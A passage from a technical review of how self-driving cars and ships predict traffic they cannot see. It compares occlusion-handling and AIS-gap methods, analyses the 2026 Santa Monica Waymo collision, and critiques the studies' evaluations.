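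*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) used reachable sets for hidden obstacles before Koschi and Althoff did. It suggests a compromise in which the car always keeps the option of an emergency stop, but uses the probability of a conflict to decide how comfortable that stop needs to be. Where hidden traffic is unlikely, the car can approach faster, though it will occasionally have to brake hard. This reduces unnecessary slowing at junctions, but it doesn't help when a pedestrian could appear too close for even an emergency stop.

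### Remembering which areas were empty

In *Reasoning about Potential Hidden Traffic Participants by Tracking Occluded Areas*, Wang, Burger and Stiller use a car's past sensor views to rule out some hidden vehicles. For example, if the sensors have just detected that a side street is empty, the car doesn't need to plan for a speeding vehicle hidden there.

Their program represents each hidden stretch of lane as a chart with position on one axis and speed on the other. At first, it assumes that a hidden vehicle could be anywhere in the stretch, at any speed from zero to the speed limit. The program divides the chart into small rectangles of 0.2 m by 1 m/s. At every time step, it moves and enlarges the rectangles to allow for braking and acceleration, and deletes any that overlap a part of the lane that the car's sensors now show to be empty. It then merges overlapping rectangles to limit their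 number.

Suppose a row of trees hides 20 m of road, and the car has watched both ends for three seconds without seeing a vehicle enter or leave. A vehicle travelling at 13 m/s would have come out within about 1.5 seconds. Any vehicle still hidden must have averaged less than 6.7 m/s, so the planner can allow for a slower vehicle.

Wang and colleagues compared this with the worst-case method from 2018 in two simulated scenes. The program ruled out almost all hidden vehicles after about 3.5 seconds when the car merged from a side road, and after about 2.5 seconds at a junction where a slow vehicle blocked the view. In both scenes, the car braked less and kept a higher speed than with the worst-case method. Tracking one hidden stretch took less than 30 milliseconds per step on a laptop.

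The method assumes that vehicles follow the centre of the lane and never reverse. It also needs both ends of the hidden stretch to be visible. At the corner of a building, where the side street continues out of view, a new vehicle could enter unseen, so the method gives the same result as the worst-case method. The tests used an ideal sensor and no pedestrians. Pedestrians are harder to rule out because they can come out of doorways and parked cars. Koschi and Althoff's program can also treat a door as a place where a phantom may appear, but someone has to mark the door on the map.

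### Searching for the worst hidden vehicle

*Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* (Tan, Lei and Ukkusuri, 2026) also uses past views, but to find the hidden vehicle that would cause the most trouble. In the first stage, the program generates thousands of possible hidden road users with different positions and speeds. It traces each one back in time and keeps it only if at least one possible past path would have stayed out of sight, on the road and within physical limits.

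In eight scenes from Waymo's motion dataset, checking 20 earlier frames instead of one reduced the average number of possibilities per scene by 18%, from 3,735 to 3,046. The reduction ranged from 5% to 35%, depending on how much the view had changed. Most possibilities remained, so memory alone doesn't solve the problem of excessive caution.

The second stage searches for

$$\min_{\tau_h}\;\max_{\tau_e}\;J(\tau_e,\tau_h)$$

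where $\tau_h$ is the hidden vehicle's path, $\tau_e$ is the ego vehicle's response and $J$ scores the resulting drive. A collision gets the worst possible score, while other drives lose points for delay, discomfort or passing too close. Suppose one hidden vehicle would force the ego vehicle to slow gently, for a score of 95, and another would force it to brake hard, for a score of 80. The search chooses the second, even if both would have hit the ego vehicle on its original path.

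In six of the eight scenes, the search found a hidden vehicle that would have caused a collision under the original plan, but it also found a response that avoided the collision. The scores in these scenes ranged from 85 to 96 out of 100. In the other two, the search found no vehicle that would cause a collision.

These results are less reassuring than they appear because the formula bases the response on the hidden vehicle's whole path, while a real car can't react to that vehicle until it comes into view. The search also covers only a limited number of paths, so finding no dangerous vehicle doesn't prove that none exists, as Tan and colleagues point out. The search is better suited to finding difficult test cases for a planner than to certifying a plan on the road.

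### Learning a risk map

Where reachable sets treat every permitted movement alike, *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments* gives more weight to movements that resemble real traffic. Its training program places vehicles in hidden lanes and generates possible paths for them with a diffusion model. Recorded traffic contains few dangerous encounters with hidden vehicles, so the program steers these paths towards other vehicles while trying to keep them on the road. It then calculates the risk for each 0.5 m cell of the map:

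$$R_{total}=\alpha R_{flow}+\beta R_{collision}$$

$R_{flow}$ is high where many possible paths pass, and $R_{collision}$ is high where those paths come close to the ego vehicle's path at the same time. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fixed. A trained network estimates this risk from the road map and the shape of the visible area in 6.7 milliseconds. The planner adds a cost equal to risk times speed squared, so halving the speed in a risky place cuts the cost there to a quarter.

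The researchers compared planners in 100 Waymo scenes in which a hidden agent interacts with the ego vehicle. Time to collision is how long two road users have before they would collide on their current courses:

| Planner | Shortest time to collision | Frames per scene with less than 3 s |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores hidden areas | 3.59 s | 16.3 |
| Uses Scene Informer's predicted paths | 4.32 s | 14.4 |
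| Sets a speed limit from reachable sets | 4.37 s | 10.6 |
| Risk map trained on recorded traffic only | 4.91 s | 10.0 |
| Risk map trained with generated vehicles | 7.72 s | 5.4 |

Most of the improvement comes from the generated vehicles. But the results don't show that the risk map makes a car less cautious than reachable sets do, which was one of the aims. A car can increase its time to collision just by driving more slowly, and the paper reports no travel times or delays. Every scene also contains an important hidden agent, so, as with Chahe and colleagues' clips, the test can't measure false alarms.

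In this open-loop test, the planner could change only the car's speed along a fixed path. The risk values aren't probabilities, because the training program was designed to make the hidden vehicles dangerous. The network's input leaves out other road users' movements, so a taxi braking at a crossing doesn't change the map. The network also learns only from hidden vehicles, not hidden pedestrians.

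### The collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, one of Waymo's driverless cars hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She reported minor injuries. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth through its right rear door, on the side away from the Waymo car's lane. She then moved towards the front of that vehicle and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV ahead.

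The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph (7.6 m/s). The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15-mph school zone had ended about 12 m earlier. She came from the car's left and it hit her near its right headlight, so she was almost across its path.

The SUV hid the girl from the approaching car. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the system detected her as soon as she began to emerge, and that the car braked to under 6 mph before contact. If so, the detector worked, and a better forecast of her visible movement could have gained very little time.

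The car couldn't have predicted which gap a child would come through, but there was good reason to expect children nearby. It had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the document with which the US road safety regulator opened its investigation, mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby at drop-off time. If its map included the pavements, Koschi and Althoff's method would allow for hidden pedestrians in such a place. The other three methods plan only for hidden vehicles.

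Waymo also reports that, according to its own model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. This comparison appears to take the car's initial speed of 17 mph as given, so it concerns how quickly the car reacted. A careful driver might have passed the queue more slowly.

A simple calculation shows how much the initial speed mattered. With constant braking over a fixed distance, the square of the speed falls by the same amount whatever the initial speed. A car that slows from 17 to 6 mph could therefore have stopped completely from

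$$\sqrt{17^2-6^2}=15.9\text{ mph}$$

At 15 mph, the car would have stopped just before reaching the girl if it had braked equally hard from the same place. This is only an estimate, based on Waymo's approximate speeds. The 15-mph limit no longer applied, so the estimate doesn't show that the car broke a rule.

The public accounts don't state how far away the car was when the girl became visible, or whether its software had allowed for hidden pedestrians when it chose its speed. Waymo's post doesn't give the reaction time or braking strength used in its model of the human driver. NHTSA describes the SUV as double-parked, but the NTSB places it in the queue.

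NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough for its surroundings and how the system is meant to behave in and around school zones. The NTSB has not determined a probable cause, and its *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists the collision as an ongoing case.

### A second viewpoint

A camera on the other side of the queue might have shown the girl before she stepped into the road. The NTSB based its account partly on video from a school surveillance camera, but did not report that the camera could send warnings to passing cars. A roadside camera or another vehicle that can send such warnings could alert a car to a pedestrian its own sensors cannot see.

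The benefit depends on how early the warning arrives. At 17 mph, each second of warning gives the car another 7.6 m, and braking to a stop at 6 m/s² takes only 4.8 m. Suppose detecting the girl, sending the message and processing it take 0.3 seconds altogether. If the camera first sees her 1.3 seconds before she comes into the car's view, the car gets one second of warning and can stop in time.

The delay also makes the reported position out of date. In 0.3 seconds, a child running at 3 m/s moves 0.9 m and the car moves 2.3 m. The message therefore needs an accurate time stamp so that the receiving car can estimate the child's current position from the reported one.

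A second viewpoint can also reduce unnecessary caution. If a camera shows that the gap between two vehicles is empty, the planner can remove the phantom pedestrian there. But within 0.3 seconds of the image, someone outside the camera's view walking at 2 m/s could move 0.6 m into the gap, so the planner has to shrink the empty area by that much at each open edge.

The planner must treat an area without a recent report as unknown, because the camera may have failed or a bus may be blocking its view too. Partial coverage therefore has limited benefit. If cameras show that nine of the ten gaps in a row of parked cars are empty, the car must still pass the tenth at a speed that allows for a hidden pedestrian. Vehicles could make up for some of the missing coverage by broadcasting their positions, as many ships do, but a child on foot usually has no transmitter.

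## Predicting ships from incomplete AIS reports

AIS lets a receiver follow a ship around a river bend or behind a larger vessel, where a camera would lose it. But ships report only at intervals, many small vessels have no transmitter, and some reports never reach a receiver.

### How often a ship reports

The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, sets the reporting intervals in ITU's *Technical characteristics for VHF automatic identification system using time division multiple access* (2026). Ships that must carry AIS use Class A equipment. Class B is for other vessels and reports less often. The Class B column below is for the more capable of its two types:

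| Movement | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Moored or at anchor and hardly moving | 3 min | 3 min |
| Up to 14 knots | 10 s | 30 s |
| Up to 14 knots, changing course | 3⅓ s | 30 s |
| 14–23 knots | 6 s | 15 s |
| 14–23 knots, changing course | 2 s | 5 s |
| Above 23 knots | 2 s | 5 s |

At 14 knots (7.2 m/s), a ship travels 72 m in the 10 seconds between Class A reports and 216 m in the 30 seconds between Class B reports. A small boat can complete a sharp turn in those 30 seconds, and below 14 knots Class B transponders don't report more often during a turn.

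Class B reports also become less frequent when the radio channel is crowded. The interval rises from 15 to 30 seconds at 14–23 knots, and from 5 to 15 seconds above 23 knots. A predictor therefore has the least data on small, fast boats in the busiest waters. If a Class B unit loses its speed information, it goes back to reporting every three minutes, and a boat at 20 knots travels 1.85 km in that time.

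The interval also depends on the navigational status the crew enters. The U.S. Coast Guard reminds crews to update this status after anchoring or mooring, because doing so lengthens the interval from 10 seconds to three minutes. Failing to update it on departure affects prediction more. If a Class A ship leaves its berth with its status still set to "moored", it reports only every three minutes until it exceeds 3 knots. It can move almost 280 m between reports while it joins the traffic, so it may look like a late entry although its transmitter was on the whole time.

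### Vessels without a usable signal

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) regulates international shipping. According to IMO's *AIS transponders*, its rules require AIS on three groups of ships:

- ships of 300 gross tonnage or more on international voyages
- cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more on other voyages
- passenger ships of any size

Gross tonnage is a measure of a ship's internal volume. The country where a ship is registered may exempt it.

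These rules leave out most small craft. Government of Canada's *Section 3. Which Ships use the Automatic Identification System?* names pleasure craft and fishing vessels among them. According to RYA's *Automatic identification system (AIS)*, small commercial vessels and cruising yachts don't have to carry AIS at sea, but some European inland waterways require it on larger pleasure vessels. Because of the size limit, a tanker's predictor may have no data on a fishing boat ahead.

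Ships that carry AIS must normally keep it on. IMO guidelines from 2015, quoted by the marine insurers' association IUMI, allow the master to switch it off if transmitting might endanger the ship, for example in waters with pirates. European countries and Canada drafted a proposal to revise these guidelines, *Revision of the Guidelines for the onboard operational use* (2026). A ship might also switch off its transmitter to avoid detection. In either case, the gap in reports looks the same as one caused by a broken antenna or a failed shore station.

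Jamming can remove reports by drowning out the AIS radio channels, or it can block the satellite signals a ship uses to calculate its position. In the second case, reports may still arrive but without a usable position. The U.S. Coast Guard lists the out-of-range values 91° for latitude and 181° for longitude as codes for "not available". A loader that doesn't recognise these codes will treat them as a real place. Fake satellite signals are harder to handle, because the ship then broadcasts a plausible but false position, and the mask marks it as observed.

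To find out how much traffic AIS misses, researchers need a second sensor. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CmIVTP*, provide such a comparison for four stretches of the Huangpu River in Shanghai, where they recorded AIS and video from shore cameras at the same time. These are the numbers of vessels in their 16 recordings:

| Recordings | On AIS | On camera | Shortfall on AIS |
|---|---|---|---|
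| Four long recordings for training | 281 | 362 | 22% |
| Four with little traffic | 68 | 117 | 42% |
| Four with moderate traffic | 112 | 162 | 31% |
| Four with heavy traffic | 179 | 220 | 19% |
| **All** | **640** | **861** | **26%** |

In individual recordings, the shortfall ranges from 6% to 48%. These figures are a rough measure of untracked traffic. The camera count is too high if the video tracker lost a vessel and counted it again, and the AIS count may include ships outside the picture. Still, the figures suggest that a river that looks quiet on an AIS display can be much busier, and a predictor trained only on AIS has no examples of the missing vessels.

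### Minutes instead of seconds

Ship predictors cover much longer periods than car predictors. *Towards Explainable Deep Learning for Ship Trajectory Prediction in Inland Waterways* (Legel, Söffker and colleagues, 2026) uses five minutes of history to forecast the next five on the Rhine. Chang and Kim use half an hour to forecast the next half hour on the Mississippi. At sea, *Multi-vessel Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Collision Risk Assessment* (Alam, Rodrigues-Jr and Spadon, 2025) uses one hour of history to forecast up to three hours ahead.

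A gap that would be very long for a car can be short for a ship. A car hidden for one second is missing from all of Waymo's usual observation window, while a ship that is silent for three minutes is missing from only a tenth of Chang and Kim's window. Large ships also change speed and course slowly, which makes short gaps easier to fill. But a ship can round a river bend in five minutes, so a straight line drawn across a gap that long may cross land.

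Ships also stay hidden from cameras for longer than road vehicles do. Puzicha, Wüstefeld and colleagues (2025) point out in *Visual Trajectory Prediction of Vessels for Inland Navigation* that a small vessel behind a larger one stays hidden for a long time because both move slowly. For example, a motorboat overtaking a 110 m barge on the far side from the camera, and moving only 1 m/s faster, is hidden for almost two minutes. A tracker tuned for road traffic would probably have deleted the motorboat's track by then.

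The slower pace also leaves time to ask for missing data. One AIS station can request a report from another, although ITU notes that some devices can't respond. This could help with a ship that reports rarely, but not one without a transmitter.

### DIDAM-Net: trusting filled positions less

Chang and Kim's model, DIDAM-Net (November 2026), fills the gaps in a ship's track and then learns how far to trust the filled positions. It works as follows:

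1. The program places the reports on a grid with one position per minute and fills the empty minutes, for example along a straight line. It starts a new track if a gap is longer than an hour.
2. For each gap, it records the length, the distance in time from each filled minute to the nearest real reports, and the lengths of neighbouring gaps.
3. A small network uses this information to calculate a discount $W_{t,t'}$ between zero and one for each pair of filled minutes $t$ and $t'$ in the same gap. All other pairs have $W=1$, which means no discount.
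4. A transformer encoder applies attention over the 30 minutes of history, using these discounts.
5. An LSTM predicts the next 30 positions one at a time. It also attends to the encoded history, with a separate discount for each filled minute.

The attention scores in step 4 are

$$\tilde{A}=\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}+\log W$$

where $Q$ and $K$ contain the query and key vectors for all minutes, and $d$ is the length of each vector. The softmax takes the exponential of each score, so adding $\log W$ has the same effect as multiplying that exponential by $W$.

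Suppose a ship reported at minutes 1 and 4, and the program filled in minutes 2 and 3. The table shows where the network's attention goes when it updates its description of minute 2. All four scores are equal at first, and the discounts are invented:

| Minute | Position | Score | $W$ | Score + $\log W$ | Weight without discount | Weight with discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reported | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 25% | 40% |
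| 2 | Filled | 1 | 0.3 | −0.20 | 25% | 12% |
| 3 | Filled | 1 | 0.2 | −0.61 | 25% | 8% |
| 4 | Reported | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 25% | 40% |

The real reports now get 80% of the weight instead of 50%. The filled positions still contribute, whereas an ordinary mask would reduce their weight to zero.

Chang and Kim discount pairs of filled positions within the same gap because their errors tend to be similar. If a ship follows a bend during the gap, filling in its positions along a straight line puts them all on the inside of the bend. These positions will look consistent when a network compares them, even though they are all wrong in the same direction.

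The discount depends only on the pattern of gaps, so it works with any filling method. But a five-minute gap on a straight stretch gets the same discount as one on a sharp bend if the reports around them follow the same pattern. A river map, which DIDAM-Net doesn't use, could help distinguish them.

### Results on the Mississippi

The test data cover three days in March 2023 on the lower Mississippi near New Orleans. They include 293 vessels, of which 160 are tugs or towing vessels and two are pleasure craft. The program had to fill 33% of the time steps. At least half of the gaps lasted one minute, and about nine in ten lasted no more than five minutes.

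Many of these gaps may have occurred while ships were still transmitting. The dataset has 155,457 reports, or about 530 per vessel. A moving Class A ship would send that many in an hour and a half, so the public records probably contain only some of the reports the ships sent. Chang and Kim also delete reports that lack a course or heading, which can create further gaps.

In a second test, they lengthened every gap to at least five minutes, so that the program had to fill 71% of the time steps. The table compares DIDAM-Net with TUTR, the next-best model. It gives ADE and FDE in nautical miles (1.85 km) for the best of 20 predicted paths:

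| Filling method | DIDAM-Net, original gaps | TUTR, original gaps | DIDAM-Net, longer gaps | TUTR, longer gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.252 / 0.461 | 0.282 / 0.477 | 0.226 / 0.381 | 0.268 / 0.415 |
| Cubic curve | 0.272 / 0.465 | 0.293 / 0.481 | 0.262 / 0.379 | 0.332 / 0.505 |
| Kalman filter | 0.265 / 0.444 | 0.292 / 0.496 | 0.199 / 0.295 | 0.277 / 0.441 |
| Gaussian process | 0.264 / 0.399 | 0.324 / 0.518 | 0.262 / 0.374 | 0.325 / 0.486 |

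DIDAM-Net has the lowest errors in every row, but some of the differences are small. With straight-line filling and the original gaps, its final error is 0.016 nautical miles (30 m) below TUTR's. The standard errors over five training runs are 0.028 and 0.027, so this difference could easily be due to chance. The evidence for DIDAM-Net is stronger when each model uses the filling method that suits it best. Its final error is then 0.399 nautical miles, compared with 0.477 for TUTR, with the original gaps, and 0.295 compared with 0.415 with longer ones.

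The errors are mostly lower with longer gaps, but this doesn't mean missing reports help. Chang and Kim built a separate dataset for the second test and warn against comparing the two directly. They also measure the final error at the last future minute with a real report, which tends to come earlier when gaps are longer, and the near future is easier to predict.

The discount accounts for only part of DIDAM-Net's accuracy. With cubic filling, the final error is 0.505 without the discount and 0.465 with it, which is 8% lower. This difference is only about as large as the uncertainty between training runs. Without the discount, DIDAM-Net is slightly less accurate than TUTR.

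Several of the other models are weak baselines. A vessel at the dataset's median speed of 6.3 knots travels 3.15 nautical miles in half an hour. The extended Kalman filter has a final error of 6.14 with straight-line filling, so predicting that every ship would stop would probably have been more accurate. A prediction at constant speed along the river would be a more useful baseline.

DIDAM-Net predicts a vessel's movement using only that vessel's history, so it doesn't address missing neighbours. Chang and Kim state that collision avoidance would also require a model of how vessels affect each other. Some of the neighbour-aware models they tested did much worse, but most of these were designed for pedestrians, so the comparison doesn't show that neighbours are unimportant on the Mississippi.

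When a shore station fails, several ships disappear from the data at once, and their filled positions could together distort the network's predictions. Extending the discount to attention between filled positions of different ships might reduce that effect, but Chang and Kim haven't tested this.

### Predicting several ships at once

Alam and colleagues forecast a target ship and its neighbours, then check whether any of the predicted paths come too close. They choose the neighbours by distance:

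$$R=2D$$

Here $D$ is the distance the target has travelled over a recent period, one hour in their examples, and every ship within the radius $R$ counts as a neighbour. They double $D$ to include ships coming the other way.

A radius of twice the distance the target covered in the past hour is large enough if the other ship is no faster than the target and the forecast covers no more than an hour. Suppose a tanker has just left its anchorage and covered 2 nautical miles in the past hour, so its radius is 4 nautical miles. A ferry 10 nautical miles away and approaching at 20 knots could arrive in half an hour, but it does not count as a neighbour. The radius is also too short for Alam and colleagues' two-hour forecasts. Two ships approaching each other at 12 knots each can meet within two hours if they start 48 nautical miles apart, but the rule includes only ships within 24 nautical miles.

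Despite the paper's title, neighbours don't influence the target's predicted path. The program runs the same trained model on each ship separately, using only that ship's position, speed, course and related measurements. If a neighbour has no AIS signal, the target's forecast doesn't change, but the collision check leaves that neighbour out, so the program can't warn about it.

Alam and colleagues trained the model only on tankers, using 2,548 tracks from the Gulf of St. Lawrence with positions interpolated to one every two minutes. They didn't test what happens when a neighbour is missing. The check may therefore leave out a fishing boat, or include it with a forecast based on how tankers move.

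They also report joint errors, which are meant to measure how well the model predicts a group of ships. But they average over all predicted paths instead of choosing the best, and the order of averaging doesn't affect the result. The joint error is therefore the ordinary average error over the ships in the scene, and can't show whether the model predicts how they react to each other.

The collision check needs much more accurate forecasts than the model provides. It warns when two ships are predicted to pass within 500 m of each other. In the paper's example, the ships are predicted to come within 226 m of each other after 101.6 minutes. But the model's average final error is 1,537 m after one hour and 3,002 m after two. Ships predicted to pass 226 m apart could easily pass 2 km apart, and a dangerous encounter could look safe. Alam and colleagues give no rate of false or missed warnings,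 so the check is better suited to drawing an officer's attention to a ship than to deciding how to steer around it.

### Do learned interactions make sense?

Legel and colleagues designed a model in which a person can read off which ships affect the forecast. They use AIS data from a 16 km section of the Rhine and predict all the ships in it together. Every ship there is a possible neighbour. The model gives ship $j$ this weight in the forecast for ship $i$:

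$$w_{ij}=\max(S-\Delta_{ij},\;0)$$

$\Delta_{ij}$ is the distance between the two ships along the river. $S$ is a range that the model learns for each type of encounter. The 48 types depend on whether the ships travel in the same direction, how quickly the distance between them changes, and how far apart they are across the river.

For example, if the model has learned a range of 0.5 km for oncoming ships, a ship 0.3 km away gets a weight of 0.2 and one 0.6 km away gets zero. The model then multiplies each ship's hidden state by its weight and adds the results. A missing ship adds nothing to the sum, so the model treats it like a ship out of range.

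Legel and colleagues compared three versions with a model that has no interactions. These are the final errors after five minutes:

| Version | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| No interactions | 45.1 m | 31.2 m |
| Interactions in encoder and decoder | 41.9 m | 28.8 m |
| Interactions in decoder only | 38.4 m | 25.1 m |
| Separate decoders for target and neighbours | 40.9 m | 27.3 m |

The most accurate version reduces the mean error by 15%, but its learned ranges show that it hasn't learned how ships react to each other. Each range started at 0.1 km. Training didn't increase any of them for oncoming ships, and it reduced them for approaching ships. Two ships that approach each other at 8 m/s cover the last 100 m in 12.5 seconds, while the model works in steps of one minute. An oncoming ship therefore doesn't affect the model's prediction until the two ships are almost side by side.

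Most of the improvement must come from something else. In this version, the weighted sum also includes the target's own hidden state, so the extra component may simply help the model use the target's history. Legel and colleagues suspect that the learned ranges are implausible because the sum mixes the target with its neighbours.

The version with separate decoders keeps the target out of the sum. It learned longer ranges for most approaching ships, as one would expect, but is less accurate. It also gives more weight to ships that are further away across the river. Legel and colleagues suggest that ships close to the target's line may already have settled on their course, or that ships near the edge of the channel are about to return to the middle after giving way. They haven't tested either explanation.

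In a test with missing neighbours, deleting an oncoming ship 500 m away would barely change the most accurate version's forecast, but only because the model wasn't using that ship, as with the predictors that Makansi and colleagues tested. A tester can check this beforehand from the learned ranges. The ranges also give a reason to be cautious about the small gain from neighbours in Donandt and Söffker's earlier model for the Rhine, whose attention weights are harder to interpret.

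Legel and colleagues used regular data with one position per minute and didn't test the effect of missing neighbours. They found that most errors above 300 m came from unusual events, especially ships leaving a port or a mooring. These ships often also appear late to the surrounding traffic, so the forecasts are worst for some of the ships that others most need warning about.

### Adding cameras on the shore

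A camera can show a vessel that has no transmitter. Lu and colleagues' model, CmIVTP, predicts one vessel at a time from its AIS track, its track in the video and the video frames. An image network encodes both the area around the target and the whole frame, and an attention mechanism combines the result with the two tracks.

CmIVTP has no list of neighbours and gets information about other vessels only from the camera picture. If a neighbour switches off its AIS, the forecast is unaffected as long as the camera still shows that vessel, whereas a model that relies on AIS alone would stop receiving data on it. CmIVTP has no data on a neighbour that is behind a barge or outside the picture, even if that vessel is sending AIS reports that an AIS-only model could use.

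Lu and colleagues tested the effect of missing AIS data by removing the entire AIS track of 10%, 20% or 30% of the vessels. They don't give the errors in metres, but for forecasts three minutes ahead, CmIVTP's average error was 66% higher with 30% of the tracks missing than with complete data. It was still 32% lower than that of the best competing model, which received both tracks but not the video frames.

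This test removed data from the vessels whose paths the model had to predict, so it doesn't measure the effect of a missing neighbour. Lu and colleagues write that CmIVTP explicitly models how vessels depend on each other, but its inputs contain no separate data on other vessels. When some AIS tracks were missing, adding the video frames reduced the final error by 33%. The frames also show the target up close, so this improvement could come mainly from better information about the target.

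A direct test would hide the other vessels in the video, but not the target, in encounters where the target clearly gave way.

Lu and colleagues say that fog and poor light limit cameras, and that few places have matching AIS and video data for training. Puzicha and colleagues found that a standard detector mistook many objects for vessels, including things on the shore. A false detection can add a neighbour that doesn't exist. The extra coverage is probably worth these difficulties in a harbour or at a dangerous bend, but a ship on the open sea can't rely on cameras on land.

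### Testing forecasts with missing ships

None of these studies measures how much a missing neighbour worsens a ship's forecast, and neither does Jin and colleagues' *STGDPM*. A tester could start with a busy stretch of river where most ships report regularly, choose encounters in which the target changes course or speed for another ship, and keep the target's own track complete. Three kinds of deletion would imitate the causes described above:

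- **No transmitter.** Delete every report from one neighbour, starting with the smallest vessels.
- **Infrequent reports.** Keep only one report every three minutes, as if the crew had left the status at "moored".
- **Failed shore station.** Delete the reports of all neighbours on one stretch of river for the same few minutes. Separate random gaps would be too easy, because the remaining ships could still reveal what the missing one was doing.

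The tester should measure the predicted distance to the deleted ship as well as the target's position error. With a model like Alam and colleagues', deleting the ship would not change the position error, but the program could no longer warn of a collision with that ship.
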